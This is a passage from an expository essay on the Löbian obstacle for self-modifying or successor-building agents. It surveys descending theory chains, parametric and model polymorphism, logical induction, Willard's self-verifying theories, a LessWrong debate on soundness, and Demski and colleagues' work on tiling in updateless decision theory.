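The parent can complete step 3 if the child uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a child that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five generations the agents use T₀ and can't approve any children.

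Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the chain. We can combine all these theories into one, T_ω, and an agent that uses it can approve a child that uses any Tₙ. But the agent has to pick a particular n, perhaps a million, and each later generation must use a lower one. Logicians can extend the sequence far beyond T_ω, but any descending chain of theories still ends after finitely many steps.

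Each generation can also prove less than the one before. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones according to fixed rules, and the player always wins eventually. PA proves this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ proves it for all heights, so a parent that uses T₁ can prove something its child can't.

Suppose each theory in an endless sequence U₀, U₁, U₂, … has reflection for the next one. None of them has reflection for itself as an axiom. But U₀ can prove that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in U₁ if we raise every index by 1. Because it has reflection for U₁, it therefore proves reflection for itself and is inconsistent.

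Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a way to stop this. Uₙ gets reflection for Uₙ₊₁ only if n doesn't code a contradiction in the set theory ZF. If ZF is consistent, PA can confirm this condition for each particular n by calculation. But it can't prove that the condition holds for every n, which it would have to do to raise all the indices. Every agent in the chain can now approve a child, and no theory in the chain is weaker than PA.

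Unfortunately, U₀ also proves that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent. An agent using U₀ would expect a computer search for a contradiction in ZF to succeed.

### Parametric polymorphism

Another construction in the 2013 paper, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory, P, adds a constant k to PA, with axioms of the following form:

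> If k > 0 and P proves φ(k), then φ(k − 1).

No axiom gives the value of k. To see that P is consistent, first let k be 0, which makes the new axioms trivially true. Now suppose that all the axioms are true when k is 6. Then everything P proves is also true when k is 6. The axioms are therefore true when k is 7, because the new ones state only that P's theorems hold with 6 in place of 7. Repeating this step from 0 shows that the axioms are true for any value of k.

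P avoids Löb's theorem because it can't prove that k is greater than 0. It therefore doesn't prove "if P proves φ, then φ" in general, even for sentences that don't mention k.

Suppose the agents' goal is to have no accidents for k days. On Monday, the parent considers building a child that will take over on Tuesday. The child will act only if it proves in P that there will be no accident in the k days starting Tuesday. If k > 0, the axiom lets the parent infer that there will be no accident in the k − 1 days starting Tuesday. If Monday is also safe, there will be no accident for k days. If k = 0, there is nothing to prove. So the parent can approve the child, and the child can approve its own successor in the same way. Since the reasoning works for every value of k, the designers can conclude that there will be no accident for any number of days.

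The drawback is that the agent's goal has to mention k, a device that makes the proof work but has no natural meaning for the agent.

Goals without a deadline cause further trouble. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* explains that the strongest repairs lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. For example, an agent might have to press a button once, on any day it likes. If it trusts its successor to press the button, it doesn't need to press it today. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

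With parametric polymorphism, the goal would become "someone presses the button within k days". The parent can't rule out that k is 0, which would make today the last chance, so it has to press the button itself. This prevents procrastination, but it also prevents the parent from leaving the job to a successor, even when waiting would be better.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented reflection in HOL4. Given a sentence φ, their software produces a theorem of the form "if φ has a proof in higher-order logic, then φ". They assume that a very large set-theoretic universe exists and use it to build a model of higher-order logic. Everything provable in the logic is true in this model. The software then proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside it, so φ holds if it has a proof.

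Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the logic whose proofs they reflect on doesn't include the assumption about the universe. This covers one generation. To cover more, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an endless series of larger universes and use the number of available universes much as P uses k, a method they call *model polymorphism*. It automates the logical step that a self-replacing program would need, but it requires assumptions about sets that go far beyond higher-order logic.

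### Probability in place of proof

Many agents could act on a high probability of safety instead of a proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

The best-developed version is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day as a theorem prover produces more results. We can think of each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is proved, so a probability of 60 per cent is a price of 60 cents. By definition, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

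For each n, PA proves that no proof of a contradiction in PA has n symbols or fewer. A trader who bought these statements whenever they were cheap would keep making money, so their prices must rise. Critch, in slides also titled *Logical Induction*, states that the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the statement for n approaches 1 as n grows. The 2016 paper also proves this for much longer proofs, such as those with up to 2ⁿ symbols, which the inductor couldn't have checked by day n.

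The inductor's confidence in PA's consistency covers only proofs of bounded length, and the inductor never assigns probability 1 to Con(PA) itself. Critch also states that if a theory doesn't prove a sentence, the sentence's probability stays below 1 even in the limit. By Gödel's theorem, PA doesn't prove Con(PA).

A logical inductor's confidence that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent isn't strong evidence that it is. *Logical Induction* points out that a naive program that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would satisfy the same theorem. An inductor based on PA can also learn inductively to trust stronger theories, such as ZFC (standard set theory).

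Trust in its own future probabilities matters more for an agent with successors. Such trust requires more than a match between today's probability and the average that the agent expects tomorrow. An agent that assigns 50 per cent to a sentence today might expect to assign it 0 per cent tomorrow if it's true and 100 per cent if it's false. The average matches, but tomorrow's probability would be completely wrong in either case.

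Logical inductors satisfy a stronger condition. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its probability for φ will be above 90 per cent on some later day, it assigns φ about 90 per cent or more under that supposition. This can't hold exactly, because of sentences such as "on day 1,000, my probability for this sentence will be below 50 per cent". If we suppose that the probability will be above 50 per cent, the sentence is false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) therefore gives the present inductor only limited-precision access to its future probabilities. The probability of this sentence is so close to 50 per cent that, at that precision, the inductor can't tell whether it is above or below.

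All these results concern the long run. They allow any finite number of bad judgements, and one of these could be approving a dangerous successor.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers programs that would estimate quantities from heuristic arguments. Such an estimator might change its estimate after learning that a persuasive argument exists, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but the paper says investigating it properly would require a much clearer picture of how the estimator works.

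### Would a self-verifying theory help?

A proof of consistency doesn't give the parent step 3. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) calls consistency a weak, minimal condition of soundness. For example, a child could use PA plus "PA is inconsistent", a consistent theory which proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will end. The child might then start a machine that stops only when the search ends, and the machine would never stop.

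Willard's theories prove a tangibility reflection principle as well as their own consistency. Under this principle, if Ψ has a proof, then Ψ holds when its unbounded "for all" quantifiers range only up to a tangible number x, meaning one well below some other number. The comparison below shows whether this would cover the sentences an agent needs. It is an inference from Willard's definitions, not a published result, and it assumes that parent and child use the same theory and count time in days.

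| The parent learns that the child has proved | The parent can conclude |
|---|---|
| There will be no accident in the next 1,000 days | The same |
| This program will eventually stop | The same |
| There will never be an accident | There will be no accident up to any particular day that the parent names |
| Every request will eventually get a reply | Every request up to a named day will eventually get a reply |
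| From some day on, there will be no more accidents | Nothing useful |

The last row fails because the restricted sentence means only that, for some day s, no accident happens after day s and up to day x. This is true whatever happens, because we can choose s to be x.

The results in the other rows are surprisingly good. The parent can name a day 10^100 days away, which is far enough for any practical purpose, and the theory can show by calculation that this number is tangible. An agent that used PA couldn't get even the result in the top row for all sentences of that kind, because those sentences include 0 = 1 and the agent would then have proved Con(PA).

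With a fixed deadline, all the generations can also use the same theory, with no descending chain and no need for k. If the child proves that building a grandchild will cause no accident before the deadline, the parent can accept that conclusion like any other. Pakhomov's finite models suggest a similar result for H_{<ω}. If H_{<ω} proves that some object exists, one of these models contains such an object, and any object in the model really exists.

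But Willard's principle has a separate instance for each sentence. A parent whose child has ten buttons can go through ten instances of step 3. If the child may run any program up to a million bits long, the parent needs a single statement that covers all the programs.

Depending on the version, the agent would also have to reason with few lemmas or without a proof that every day is followed by another. The principle covers only proofs in the theory itself, so it gives the parent no reason to approve a child that uses a stronger theory.

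A self-verifying theory could solve a restricted form of the problem for agents that have deadlines and need only modest mathematics. The designers would still need Willard's argument from outside the theory to know that the parent was justified in approving its successor.

### Must the agent prove that its reasoning is sound?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the parent never needed to prove step 3. No logic can guarantee that its symbols correspond to the world. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason without a mistake and still be wrong about the game. Anyone who acts on reasoning therefore has to assume, outside the logic, that the reasoning applies to the world. An agent that makes this assumption has as much reason to accept its child's proofs as its own.

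The researcher Abram Demski asked in the comments how the agent would use such an assumption. Let L be the logic, and let L′ be L plus the claim that L is sound. An agent that uses L′ to make decisions can approve a child that uses L, but not one that uses L′. The assumption "L plus this assumption is sound" would let the agent approve such a child, but it would make any ordinary theory inconsistent, as Kleene's kind of axiom does to PA.

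The post's author replied that both agents could hold the extra assumption but accept only proofs in L. Demski thought that if only the child has to stick to L, the parent has avoided the obstacle by building a less capable successor, and that if the parent has to stick to L as well, it can't prove in L that delegating is safe, which was the original problem.

The author also argued that a definition of trust must be faulty if it implies that an agent can't trust itself. Demski later conceded that it had been wrong to insist on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable. Demski noted that the 2013 paper says only that Löb's theorem *naively seems* to present an obstacle.

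The post is right that people can rely on a theory without proving it sound, and they can build that reliance into a machine. Milawa's kernel has a rule outside its logic for going from "φ is provable" to φ, and it uses this rule to switch to new proof checkers. But the builders judged that the logic could be trusted, and the kernel applies the rule whether or not they were right. The post doesn't describe an agent that could make that judgement for itself.

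It is also not always safe to trust the theory one uses. Halbach examines the thesis that anyone who accepts a theory is committed to accepting its soundness. Adding that claim gives a stronger theory, whose soundness one should then accept as well, and so on. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but adding the claim that it is sound produces a contradiction. On this view, someone choosing a theory for an agent should check the whole series of theories for consistency, not just the first.

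### Agents with no wish to change themselves

In their 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues define trust without mentioning proofs. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves in this sense.

Common theories of rational choice fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks an agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that decides after seeing heads refuses, because paying at that point only loses money. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying is worth 45 dollars on average, so the agent would like to rewrite itself in advance to pay on heads.

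Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends doing whatever one would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so an agent that follows it pays. In one version, the agent makes a single calculation to choose a policy, which specifies a response to every possible situation. Demski and colleagues show that this version tiles if the world is "fair", meaning that outcomes depend on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. For any policy under which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewrite, and in a fair world it does equally well.

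This involves little trust, since one calculation chooses every response and no later self makes a decision. It also violates the spirit of the Vingean principle. So Demski and colleagues turn to a version in which the agent chooses each response separately, when the situation arises.

An agent that makes each choice separately can do worse than one that plans its choices together. Suppose you choose between a red and a green button twice, and you know whether you are making the first or the second choice. You get 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 dollars for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If you expect your other choice to be red, red is the better choice now, so you can end up with 5 dollars instead of 10. An agent like this would gain by rewriting itself, so the theorem has to assume that such coordination problems don't arise.

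It also assumes that each modification fixes just one future response. The agent knows that its later self will choose the response with the highest expected value, but it doesn't need to know which response that is. Under these assumptions, fixing the response in advance can't be better than leaving the choice to the later self.

One especially demanding assumption is that the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it can now identify. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that if the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by some amount, it can overvalue a modification by at most that amount. For the agent to tile in the long run, the error would have to shrink towards zero as it learns, and the result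 doesn't establish that it will.

The theorem also needs an agent that can assign probabilities to statements about its own expectations. Logical induction can handle that kind of self-reference, but it works poorly with updateless decision theory, which judges actions by the agent's earliest beliefs. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done very little computation at that point. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions that might fix this, but they haven't proved a theorem yet.

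Even a complete theorem of this kind would prove only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do it. And if an agent with harmful goals met the assumptions, it would have no reason to change those goals. For that reason, Demski and colleagues also want to apply their definition with people in the parent's place, to ask when someone who understood an AI system's decisions would not want to change them.
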